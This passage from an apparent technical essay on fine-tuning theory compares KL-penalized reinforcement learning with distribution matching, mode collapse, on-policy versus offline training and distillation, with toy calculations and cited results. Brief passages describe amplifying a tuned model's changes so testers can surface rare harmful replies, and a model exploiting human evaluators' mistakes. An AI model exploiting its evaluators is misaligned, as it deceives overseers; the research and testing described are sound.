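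Working one token at a time brings back the problem with the maze, though. The ratio for a token includes V(sa) − V(s), and the soft values depend on how the first base model tends to finish its texts. In the example with tokens a and b, good endings were more common after b, so the ratios favour b. Suppose the third model also chooses evenly between a and b, but it reaches a good ending 30 per cent of the time after token a and 10 per cent of the time after token b. The exact tilt of this model chooses a with probability 0.59, but proxy tuning chooses b with probability 0.59.

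Multiplying the base model π0 by (π/π0)^k, with k > 1, and renormalizing exaggerates whatever training changed. If the tuned model π is an exact tilt at temperature β, the result is the tilt at temperature β/k. On the toy prompt, k = 2 turns the β = 1 model into the β = 0.5 model without further training.

This could help find rare behaviour that training introduced. Suppose a tuned model gives a harmful reply one time in 1,000, and its base model does so one time in 100,000. A tester who reads a hundred of the tuned model's replies will probably see no harmful ones. If training left the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged, harmful replies make up about 9 per cent of the output with k = 2 and about 91 per cent with k = 3.

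The same procedure exaggerates differences that don't come from training. With k = 10, the compressed copy of the toy base model produces C about half the time, only because of rounding. A tester could guard against this by amplifying a harmless change, such as compression, in the same way and discounting any behaviour that appears in both amplified models.

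## Distribution matching and reward maximization as two accounts of fine-tuning

An implicit reward describes a tuned model as a base model that training has pushed towards high reward. Korbak and colleagues consider this the wrong description, even when developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm. On their account, fine-tuning with a KL penalty approximates a target distribution, the tilt. Their argument has four steps:

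1. Training that only maximizes expected reward makes a language model collapse onto a few outputs.
2. A KL penalty prevents this by turning the objective into one of matching a target.
3. Other methods match a target without reinforcement learning, and they work about as well.
4. So matching explains why KL-penalized training works, and calling it reinforcement learning merely redescribes it.

Reinforcement learning fails without matching, which succeeds on its own. They call this a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for comparisons showing that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

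### Whether pure reward maximization collapses

The usual illustration of step 1 comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, who in 2021 fine-tuned a language model with a reward of 1 for any text containing "Paris" and 0 for any other. The model ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could, with very little variety, even though infinitely many sentences contain the word and a second mention adds no reward. Repetition does slightly raise the expected reward while the model doesn't yet write the word reliably. If it writes the word with probability 0.9 at each of two places, it gets the reward 99 per cent of the time instead of 90.

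Collapse is easier to explain when one text has a higher reward than all the others. The best policy then writes only that text, as with C on the toy prompt, and better exploration would only find this policy sooner. Under the Paris reward, no single text scores highest. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the fact that, under a 0-or-1 reward without a penalty, every way of dividing probability among the accepted texts earns the same expected reward. Step 1 is therefore mathematically too strong, because such a reward allows collapse but doesn't require it.

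Dropping the KL penalty doesn't always ruin a model in practice. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows curves from a run that trained OLMo-2-7B directly from the base model with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture describes as healthy. But those curves don't measure the variety of the model's outputs, and the model that Yue and colleagues trained without a penalty lost some of its ability to solve problems within 256 attempts.

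### Matching as reinforcement learning with a moving reward

Step 3 relies on generative distributional control (GDC), the method Khalifa and his co-authors proposed. GDC writes down a target π* much like the tilt and minimizes the forward KL from the target to the model. Korbak and colleagues say this isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, because the average runs over the target's texts and not the model's. But the rewriting that turned pretraining into reinforcement learning also works here, and gives an average over the model's texts:

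$$-\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi)=\sum_x \pi^*(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(x)$$

The reward is now π*(x)/π(x). Suppose the target is the base model conditioned on the judge's approval, which gives B probability 0.75 and C 0.25. At the start of training, both answers get a reward of 2.5. If the model drifts to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the reward for B falls to 1.07 while the reward for C stays at 2.5, so training favours C, whose probability is further below its target.

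*MaD-RL* (2026) uses rewards of this kind for forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from their midpoint. It applies them to tasks where the target distribution is known and a program can count how often the model gives each answer. The reverse-KL reward goes to negative infinity as an answer's target probability goes to zero, so the paper smooths a sharply peaked target first.

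GDC's reward, π*(x)/π(x), changes whenever the model does. Korbak and colleagues note that the same is true of KL-penalized training, whose full reward is r(x) + β log π0(x) − β log π(x), and give this as a reason not to regard it as standard reinforcement learning. Both methods count as reinforcement learning only if a reward may depend on the current policy. Step 3 therefore shows that fine-tuning can work without a fixed reward, but not that the two families of algorithm are different.

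### Whether variety is worth having

AI safety researchers who discussed the argument with Korbak mostly accepted that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate problems. Some doubted that the target should be spread out at all. They argued that if a model's beliefs favour one answer, the model should always give that answer, because choosing at random can't improve on it.

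Variety helps when several answers are sampled, but these critics wanted the reward itself to encourage it. Suppose one of two answers is right, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.4. A model that always gives the first answer succeeds 60 per cent of the time, however many samples are drawn. Two independent samples from a model that gives each answer half the time include the right one 75 per cent of the time. A model rewarded for solving the problem given that its previous attempt failed would try the first answer and then the second, so it would always succeed by the second attempt. Keeping the model close to web text seems an indirect way to get this useful variety. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

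The history of the penalty fits that view fairly well. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL near a chosen value, changing β by at most 2 per cent per update, according to the RLHF Book. Developers who saw β as part of their target would be unlikely to let it change during training.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards variety more directly, by dividing each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing it. If training treats the scaled reward as a constant in each update, the model's probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards. On the toy prompt, the model then never answers A, answers B a third of the time and answers C two thirds of the time, with no KL penalty. A penalty is then needed only to keep the model near its reference. This gives the critics what they asked for, but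 the reward again depends on the model's own probabilities.

Korbak replied that training that changes a model only slightly still amounts to updating a prior, even without an explicit penalty. He also defended the prior because web text contains human knowledge, rules of reasoning and values, and may already be roughly what people want. Learning a small correction to it would then be easier than learning good behaviour from scratch, and the reward model would only have to be accurate on text resembling web text. Another participant added that if people can't reliably judge whether a complex answer is true, staying close to existing text is an important protection against a model exploiting their mistakes.

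How much the KL penalty protects against unwanted actions depends on how much probability the reference model gives them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses a reference model that imitates a trusted demonstrator by Bayesian reasoning. In unfamiliar situations, such an imitator gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, especially simple ones. Policies that nearly maximize reward tend to be simple, so their KL penalty can be small. For instance, if the imitator gives weight 2⁻²⁰ to a rule with a 20-bit description, following that rule adds at most 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats to the total KL, however long the model follows it. Over 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0014 nats per token. The analysis assumes an idealized imitator, and a real base model might give such actions more or less probability.

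Korbak traced the remaining disagreement to whether people want a language model to be a decision-maker acting in a world or a model of a probability distribution over texts. A model that sends queries to a search engine has a separate distribution over actions in each situation, and pure reinforcement learning would reduce each distribution to the single best action. He granted that this is arguably desirable in that case. He suggested that for a conversational store of knowledge, staying close to human writing might be valuable in itself.

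The inference account is also a weaker guide to decision-making than to text generation. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* finds that when agents must act to learn what the rewards are, the popular approximation of reinforcement learning as inference can do badly even on very basic problems, though a small change to the method fixes this. This failure doesn't arise when a known reward scores a single finished reply.

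### Where the accounts agree and where they part

The penalized objective equals a constant minus β times the reverse KL from the model to the tilted base model. For any β above zero, the two accounts are therefore equivalent and give the same ranking of any set of networks.

The two accounts differ when developers match the tilted distribution under a divergence other than the reverse KL. If the network can represent that distribution, the optimum is the same, because every such divergence is smallest there. Otherwise the network can only approximate it, and the errors fall in different places under the mode-covering forward KL than under the mode-seeking reverse KL.

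The two accounts also differ at β = 0, where pure reward maximization no longer has a unique target. The tilt still has a limit, the base model conditioned on approval, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. No one can train directly on the reverse KL to the filtered model, because a network assigns every rejected text some probability and the filtered model assigns it none, so the divergence is always infinite. The forward KL to the same target is usually finite.

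### A diverse target and a collapsed model

Dymetman uses this to explain why training with 0-or-1 rewards reduces variety. The difference in score between two policies is their difference in acceptance rate, minus β times their difference in KL from the base model. When β is small, a slightly higher acceptance rate outweighs almost any loss of variety.

In his example, there are five outputs and the judge accepts three. One policy is right 93 per cent of the time and spreads its answers almost as the filtered model does. Another is right 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 per cent of cases. The second policy scores higher than the first whenever β is below about 0.064. The filtered model scores higher than both, but training may not be able to reach it.

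He then trained a model too simple to represent the filtered model. It writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and chooses the last based only on the middle one. The judge accepts a sequence if the last token equals the first. It accepts about 35 per cent of the base model's sequences. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, spread over nine correct sequences.

| β | Most probable sequences after training | Entropy |
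| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many others | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) | 0.04 |

The model became almost always right but lost nearly all its variety. Dymetman attributes this to the combination of a small β and a limited model. That explains the fall from nine sequences to three, because the model can avoid errors only if the middle token determines the last one. It doesn't explain the fall from three to one. A model that writes 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions is also always right and has a smaller KL from the base model, so it scores higher than the model that writes only 000, but gradient ascent didn't reach it.

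Dymetman saw a related failure in a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. When β was small, training from the base model still collapsed, but starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem considerably. So the training path matters at least as much as the limits of the network.

In this experiment, the simple model that best matches the filtered model by forward KL still gives varied answers, but it is right only 39 per cent of the time, barely better than the base model. Whether that is better than always answering 000 depends on whether we want one correct answer or many different ones, and we can't settle that with the mathematics of matching.

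Dymetman also suggests that developers state the acceptance rate they want instead of choosing β. Reaching a 90 per cent acceptance rate takes β = 0.23 if the base model's rate is 10 per cent, and β = 0.45 if it is 50 per cent. A fixed β therefore sets different target rates for different base models and prompts.

### A target that is narrow to begin with

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the target itself. Any two outputs of the tilt have the probability ratio

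$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)}=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi_0(y)}\,e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so perfect training would produce nearly a single answer. Solutions with equal reward keep the base model's proportions at every β. If the base model writes one solution a hundred times less often than another, the first remains a hundred times rarer after fine-tuning. *SAGE* (2026) also tries to overcome this limitation.

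The exponential tilt explains collapse well when rewards are graded, as in RLHF. When rewards are 0 or 1, it explains why rare solutions stay rare. It does not explain why pass@256 falls after reinforcement learning, because an exact tilt could not cause that fall.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), keeps the KL penalty and changes the rewards. It takes a good answer that is likely under the base model as an anchor, and raises the reward of each less likely good answer until its tilted probability equals the anchor's. On the toy prompt with β = 0.1, the judge's reward for C rises from 1 to 1.11. This makes B and C equally likely, whereas B is three times as likely as C under the original rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues report more varied outputs without loss of quality, both in language models and in models that generate molecules.

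Giving every acceptable text equal probability is an odd goal if taken literally. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts a clear proof and a vast number of rambling ones, so a uniform distribution over accepted texts would consist almost entirely of rambling. MARA presumably avoids this in practice because it can raise the reward only of answers the model samples. Developers still have to decide which differences between answers matter.

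### Training methods that aim at coverage

Replacing a reverse KL with a forward KL can mean two things, which helps explain why experiments disagree. A developer may change the divergence from the target, as GDC does, or the penalty that keeps the model near its reference. Changing the penalty changes the optimum, as with GRPO's K3 estimate, and the new optimum isn't necessarily diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues add that training with the new penalty doesn't minimize a forward KL to that optimum.

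In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute falling success over many attempts to the reverse KL. Dymetman cites their work as evidence that forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon alternatives improve both pass@1 and pass@k. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that the reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because the forward KL kept the model's entropy higher than was useful. This result comes from one small model, but it supports the critics who doubted that more variety is always better.

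In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) approximate a forward KL without sampling from the target. For each prompt, they sample a group of answers and build a target distribution over the group, with weights proportional to e^(r/α), where r is the reward and α is a temperature. They compare this target with the answers' relative probabilities under the model, corrected for length, and add the squared difference to the usual loss. If two of four answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, the target at α = 1 is 0.37 for each correct answer and 0.13 for each wrong one, even if the model gives one correct answer a much higher probability than the other.

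The experiments used combinatorial problems such as routing, where many answers are valid but few are nearly optimal. The score compares an answer's quality with that of a near-optimal solution.

| Test | Standard GRPO | With group matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems given as text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Problems given as images | 38.4% | 43.1% |

Gains on mathematics were about 2 per cent. These figures measure answer quality, and Li, Li and colleagues infer from them that the model kept exploring. The group target also omits the base model's probabilities and covers only answers the model already produced, so the method matches a reward distribution within each sample rather than the tilt of the base model over all texts.

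In *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), Zhu, Guo and colleagues train diffusion language models to match the tilted distribution. These models fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The method samples answers from a recent copy of the model, weights each by how much more likely the tilt makes it, and trains on the weighted answers as if they were ordinary text. It raised accuracy by up to 39.63 percentage points over earlier reinforcement learning methods and up to 67.97 over the base model.

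Those are best cases, and matching may not explain all of the improvement. A diffusion model needs a lot of computation to calculate the probability of a whole answer, so the earlier methods approximated it crudely by treating the words as independent. The new loss changes the divergence and also avoids that approximation.

### A target that moves with the model

Even pure reward maximization can be written as distribution matching. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the main training methods by their target distribution and divergence.

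| Method | Target | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | The dataset | Forward KL |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | The teacher | Forward KL |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | The teacher | Reverse KL |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 | The model's own correct answers | Forward KL, approximately |

For the last row, let ρ be the model's success rate on a prompt. The target is the model conditioned on being correct, which gives each correct answer 1/ρ times its current probability, so the forward KL from the target to the model is −log ρ. This KL is 0.916 for the toy base model under the judge. Lowering it raises log ρ, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raises ρ. The two objectives have gradients in the same direction on any single prompt, but relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, the logarithm gives a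 prompt solved 1 per cent of the time 50 times as much weight as one solved half the time.

Distribution matching therefore has the same weakness as the claim that every system maximizes some reward. We can always compute a target from the model itself, just as we can always use its log-probabilities as the reward. The exponential tilt is a more informative target because developers fix it in advance, and a trained model can observably fail to match it.

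An ideal update preserves the proportions among correct answers, but real updates are noisy because they use only a few samples. Huang, Yan and colleagues study this noise in a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with a reward of 1 for every sample. On average its parameters don't move, but its entropy tends to fall. Suppose the model is evenly split between B and C, and one noisy update shifts it to 60–40 in either direction with equal chance. The average probability of B is still one half, but the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Their proof assumes that entropy is a concave function along each possible update. The same result holds if every sample gets a reward of −1, although one would expect penalizing the most frequent answers to spread the model out.

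To limit this drift, Huang, Yan and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty, which applies to the distribution over correct answers. An ordinary KL penalty also penalizes the model for becoming correct more often. In the toy example, the ordinary penalty for moving from the base model to the filtered model is 0.916, even though B and C keep their ratio of three to one. The conditional penalty would be zero, because it depends only on that ratio. They report that the conditional penalty preserves variety while restricting gains in reward less than the ordinary one.

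### One optimum, different models

These results make it harder to state the difference between a base model and a tuned model in terms of objectives. Two developers could choose the same base model, judge and β, and train toward the same tilt, one with forward KL and the other with reverse KL. The first could end up with a model that gives many answers, some of them wrong, and the second with a model that always gives the same right answer. In Dymetman's experiments, changing only the starting point of training changed the result.

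An observer who calculates an implicit reward would attribute that accident to the reward. Suppose the judge accepts B and C equally, but training collapses the toy model to 0.005 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.005 for C. At β = 1 the implicit rewards of B and C are 1.19 and −3.00, which wrongly implies that the judge would choose B over C 98 per cent of the time.

A narrow range of outputs is poor evidence that a model has goals a base model lacks. A model can lose variety even when every output earns the same reward, and a base model's outputs become just as narrow if a program always picks the most likely token. The type of divergence minimized in training doesn't distinguish models with such goals from base models either. A student that copies a base model by training on the student's own samples minimizes the same reverse KL that RLHF uses, with the base model as the target. The student's reward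 is the base model's log-probability plus an entropy bonus. Every base model trivially maximizes this reward when it is computed from its own log-probabilities. Here developers actually train on it, and if training succeeds, the result is another base model.

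## Whether sampling from the model itself separates reinforcement learning from imitation

Two methods that aim at the same distribution can still learn from different text. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) use text that people wrote, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples and the rewards they receive. Some people therefore think the real dividing line is between imitation and on-policy training, which uses samples from the model itself.

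The training updates show where the two differ. Let D be the demonstrations for a prompt and π the model in training. Let A(x) be the advantage, which here means the reward of completion x minus the average reward of the model's completions. SFT and a basic policy-gradient method change the parameters in these directions:

$$g_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\nabla\log\pi(x)\big],\qquad g_{\mathrm{RL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[A(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\big]$$

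Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the policy gradient both change the log-probabilities of sampled completions. SFT takes its samples from the dataset and raises all their log-probabilities with equal weight. The policy gradient takes its samples from the model, raises the log-probabilities of those with above-average reward and lowers the rest.

Suppose that, on the toy prompt, the demonstrations always give B ("Paris.") and the judge accepts both B and C. The first update from the base model changes the scores that go into the softmax as follows, up to a step-size factor.

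| Update | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on demonstrations of B | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |
| Policy gradient with the judge's reward | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

SFT lowers C's score because no demonstrator wrote C. The policy gradient raises C's score because the judge accepts C. The increase is a third of B's because the model writes C a third as often as B.

### Errors that build up

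In SFT, a model trains on prefixes from the dataset, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1 per cent of the time as long as the text so far resembles its training data, and gets every token wrong after its first mistake. In a 200-token reply, about 114 tokens will be wrong on average. If the model could recover at once from each mistake, the average would be 2. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the classic argument for letting a learner act during training. The learner then sees the situations its own mistakes lead to and can learn how to handle them.

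Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the argument carries over to language models, because a model can only add tokens and can't undo a mistake unless it is given a way to. This objection seems weaker for models that reason at length, because they can write that a step was wrong and try another. The wrong step stays in the text, but the answer need not depend on it.

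### Four combinations

Whether training is on-policy and whether it uses a reward are separate questions, and developers use methods with all four combinations of answers.

| Method | On-policy? | Reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining and SFT | No | No |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | Yes, implicit in people's preferences |
| On-policy distillation | Yes | No, only a teacher to match |
| Policy-gradient training, such as PPO and GRPO | Yes | Yes |

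A method can also move between rows without changing its loss. In online DPO, the model generates new replies, a reward model ranks them, and training applies the usual DPO loss to the best and worst.

Sampling from the model can even leave the average update unchanged. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) pairs each demonstration with a reply from the model and trains the model to prefer the demonstration. Swamy and colleagues prove that, for a linear version of the loss, the average update is exactly that of SFT. The model's own samples contribute only the term

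$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(x)]=\nabla\sum_x\pi(x)=\nabla 1=0$$

which vanishes because probabilities always add up to one.

The table's "No" for on-policy distillation depends on what counts as a reward. The student π writes a reply x, and training weights the gradient of log π(x) by log(π_t(x)/π(x)), where π_t is the teacher. This is the policy gradient with a log-ratio in place of the advantage, so the "No" becomes a "Yes" if a reward may depend on the student's current probabilities.

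### Why on-policy distillation often beats imitation of the teacher

A student can also learn by SFT on text the teacher wrote. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that helped popularize on-policy distillation in 2025, attributed the advantage of on-policy distillation over SFT to compounding error. SFT teaches the student to continue the teacher's prefixes, whereas on-policy distillation corrects the student on prefixes it wrote itself. Huang, Yan and colleagues criticize this account because the teacher's predictions may be unreliable on prefixes the teacher would never have written.

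One proposed explanation is noise. Suppose the student already matches the teacher, and both have the toy base model's probabilities. SFT on a single sample still moves the student, even though it has nothing left to learn. If the sample is C, C's score goes up by 0.9 and the other two go down. These movements cancel only on average. In on-policy distillation, the log-ratio is zero for every sample, so the student does not move. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that on-policy distillation also remains less noisy than SFT when the student is close to this point.

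When the student is far from the teacher, training on the student's own samples can become noisier than SFT. If the student writes A 60 per cent of the time and the teacher gives A a probability of one in a million, every sample of A gets a weight of −13.3. Under some conditions, the resulting noise is arbitrarily larger than that of SFT.

The experiments used small models and averaged scores over three sets of mathematics problems. In the first three rows, the teacher is the student model after some steps of reinforcement learning. In the last two, the teacher is JustRL, a separately trained reasoning model.

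| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | After SFT | After on-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50 steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 100 steps | 8.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

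The collapse in the last row is large enough to take seriously. The gains with nearby teachers are a point or less, from one training run each, so they fit the noise explanation but do little to confirm it. The first three students also outperformed their teachers with both methods, which isn't explained by how well a student copies its teacher. Huang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers the training data but not generalization to new problems. For distant teachers, they mention the simple remedy of starting with SFT and switching to on-policy distillation later.

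If the noise explanation is right, sampling from the student gives a better estimate of the direction to the teacher when the two are close. The target is the same with either method.

### Rewards for predicting the corpus

Since 2025, researchers have also applied on-policy training with rewards to the task of pretraining. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a model part of a text and had it reason at length before predicting what comes next. The model made eight attempts at each position, and each attempt earned 1 if its prediction matched the actual continuation and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained the model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using mainly tokens that were hard for a small model to predict.

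On the hardest positions in held-out text, the starting model predicted 20.4 per cent of tokens correctly when it answered directly and only 1.4 per cent when it reasoned first. After training, it predicted 23.8 per cent correctly with reasoning. Most of that gain only brought its accuracy with reasoning up to the level of direct prediction. Training also raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from 68.9 to 71.1 per cent.

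The starting model already had long chains of reasoning from distillation. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, object that this makes it unclear whether the method helps base models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a true base model, with a different reward. The model writes a thought c before the next token y of a document, and the thought earns

$$r(c)=\log p(y\mid s,c)-\log\bar p(y\mid s)$$

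where s is the preceding text and p̄ is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model, which predicts without a thought. Averaged over the corpus, this reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy that the thought brings about, so the pretraining loss has become the reward. Training changes only how the model writes its thoughts. The corpus token comes in only through the score.

The two rewards have different optima. On the toy prompt, a reward of 1 for a match is highest on average for a model that always predicts "What". Under the log-probability reward, a thought that pushed "What" from 0.6 to 0.99 would receive −1.18 on average, and a thought that left the correct probabilities alone would receive 0. So training on matches rewards a model for departing from the corpus's proportions, while training on log-probabilities still rewards it for predicting the corpus as well as it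 can.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared their method with ordinary pretraining on the same tokens. The scores are averages over a set of mathematics and science tests, before and after identical SFT and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before further tuning | After further tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| With more ordinary pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| With rewards for useful thoughts | 36.0 | 42.5 |

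The advantage reportedly held when ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much data to equalize computation. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) extends the idea from the next token to the next segment of unlabelled text.

These methods are on-policy and use a reward, but the reward is for predicting text that people wrote, so a developer could use one and call the result a base model. Training on-policy with a reward therefore doesn't determine what kind of model results, because the reward can be for different things. On-policy sampling does change the training data, because the model generates the thoughts and no corpus has to include them.

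### Online and offline preference training

Preference training is the cleanest test of what on-policy samples contribute, because the same human judgments can be used for both offline and online training. Offline methods such as DPO fit the policy directly to people's comparisons, while online methods such as RLHF use the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's own samples.

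In theory, fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood and then finding its optimal policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. This holds under Swamy and colleagues' assumptions that the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, and that training reaches the optimum. The results match because fitting the policy directly only rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. With a reference model, both procedures reach DPO's optimum. The reward model is also trained only on the comparisons, so its scores for new replies contain no new human judgments.

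In practice, online methods have usually outperformed offline ones. Swamy and colleagues review several comparisons from 2024 that found this and explained it in different ways. Tang and colleagues concluded that feedback on a model's own samples is valuable in itself. Song and colleagues showed that DPO needs comparisons covering more kinds of reply; otherwise, it fails to keep the policy near its reference. Tajwar and colleagues argued that online training does better when the best replies lie outside the dataset.

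To test such explanations, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online training. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgments. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of preference data. Nearly tripling the number of posts for the online step barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make the optimization easier.

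Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from less data. The online procedure then considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, whereas offline training has to search among all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy worked nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

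Swamy and colleagues then looked for tasks where judging should be as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about 1 per cent at most. It gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with one particular human summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary. The two-word test is ambiguous because short texts also leave little room for errors to compound. The ROUGE-L test is more informative because its summaries were of normal length. But nobody has measured the complexity of the judge and the writer inside these networks, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

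The practical comparison between online and offline training has shifted since 2024. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO carefully and got much higher scores from it than earlier work had, so part of the older gap probably came from weak baselines. That fits Lambert's view that the remaining gap is small. The remaining benefit of sampling from the model seems to come from a judge that generalizes well. In principle, a program could compute the best policy for that judge without sampling from the model, although the computation would be infeasible for real text.

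### What on-policy training preserves

Tuning a model for one task can damage its other abilities, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training does less damage. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for SFT and for GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. Dong and colleagues saw an extreme case of this, when further next-token training on their mathematics corpus cut their starting model's accuracy on checkable questions from 51.2 to 10.7 per cent. Reinforcement pre-training on the same corpus raised it to 56.3 per cent.

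Shenfeld and colleagues attribute forgetting to how far the tuned model has moved from the original, which they measured by the forward KL on the new task's prompts. In a small image-recognition task, a single curve of forgetting against KL fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning, and the KL accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, R² was 0.71.

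Unlike SFT, on-policy training uses the model's own samples and lowers the probability of bad ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Samples | Learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Less |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, repeated as it changes | The model's own | No | Less |
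| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Fixed dataset | Yes | More |
| SFT | Fixed dataset | No | More |

Only the source of the samples mattered in the earlier experiments, but two further experiments show that SFT on a suitable dataset can limit forgetting at least as well as reinforcement learning. The image task had many equally correct output distributions, so the researchers could calculate the one closest to the original network's. SFT on labels from that distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

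Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward reaches the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. On the toy prompt, this is the base model without A, with B at 75 per cent and C at 25. They model training as a repeated cycle of reweighting the model's samples and fitting the model to the result. Following the average policy gradient in small steps on the toy scores gives a different result. By the time A has fallen to 1 per cent, B has risen to 95 and C has dropped to 4, because the more common correct answer gets the larger push at every step. On-policy training therefore tends to stay close to the original model, but whether it does depends on the details, as does the loss of variety in the collapsed models described earlier.

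### Strategies that no dataset contains

A stronger version of the proposal is that reinforcement learning could produce behaviour that imitation can't, because SFT can only raise the probability of text in a dataset, while on-policy training with rewards can reinforce a strategy that nobody has written down.

On-policy training samples from the model as it changes, so it can find solutions that the base model almost never produces. Suppose a problem has a quick solution that takes two unusual steps, each of which makes a correct answer somewhat more likely on its own. The base model takes each step once in a thousand attempts, independently of the other. In 10,000 attempts, it takes each step about ten times, and the expected number of attempts with both is 0.01. Rewarding correct answers makes each step more common. Once each appears in a tenth of attempts, about one attempt in a hundred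 combines them, and training can reinforce the combination. Those 10,000 attempts from the base model would almost certainly not include it. Repeatedly fine-tuning on successful attempts and sampling again from the new model is also on-policy training with a reward, even if every round uses the SFT loss.

The word "only" makes the stronger version an overstatement, though. A search program can try many combinations of steps, check the results and store the good ones in a dataset, without updating the model during the search. On-policy training, meanwhile, can reinforce only what the model samples. If the reward in the example came only from the combination, 10,000 attempts would almost certainly produce nothing to reinforce, whereas a textbook or a teacher's worked solution could supply the two steps directly.

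Base models can have this advantage too. Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded thoughts that a base model produced during pretraining, and any useful habit among those thoughts could be new. Developers can also transfer the advantage to another model. Once one model has found a strategy by reinforcement learning, they can record its outputs and train a second model on them by SFT, and the second model learns the strategy without receiving a reward.

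## Whether the implicit reward concerns the world or only text

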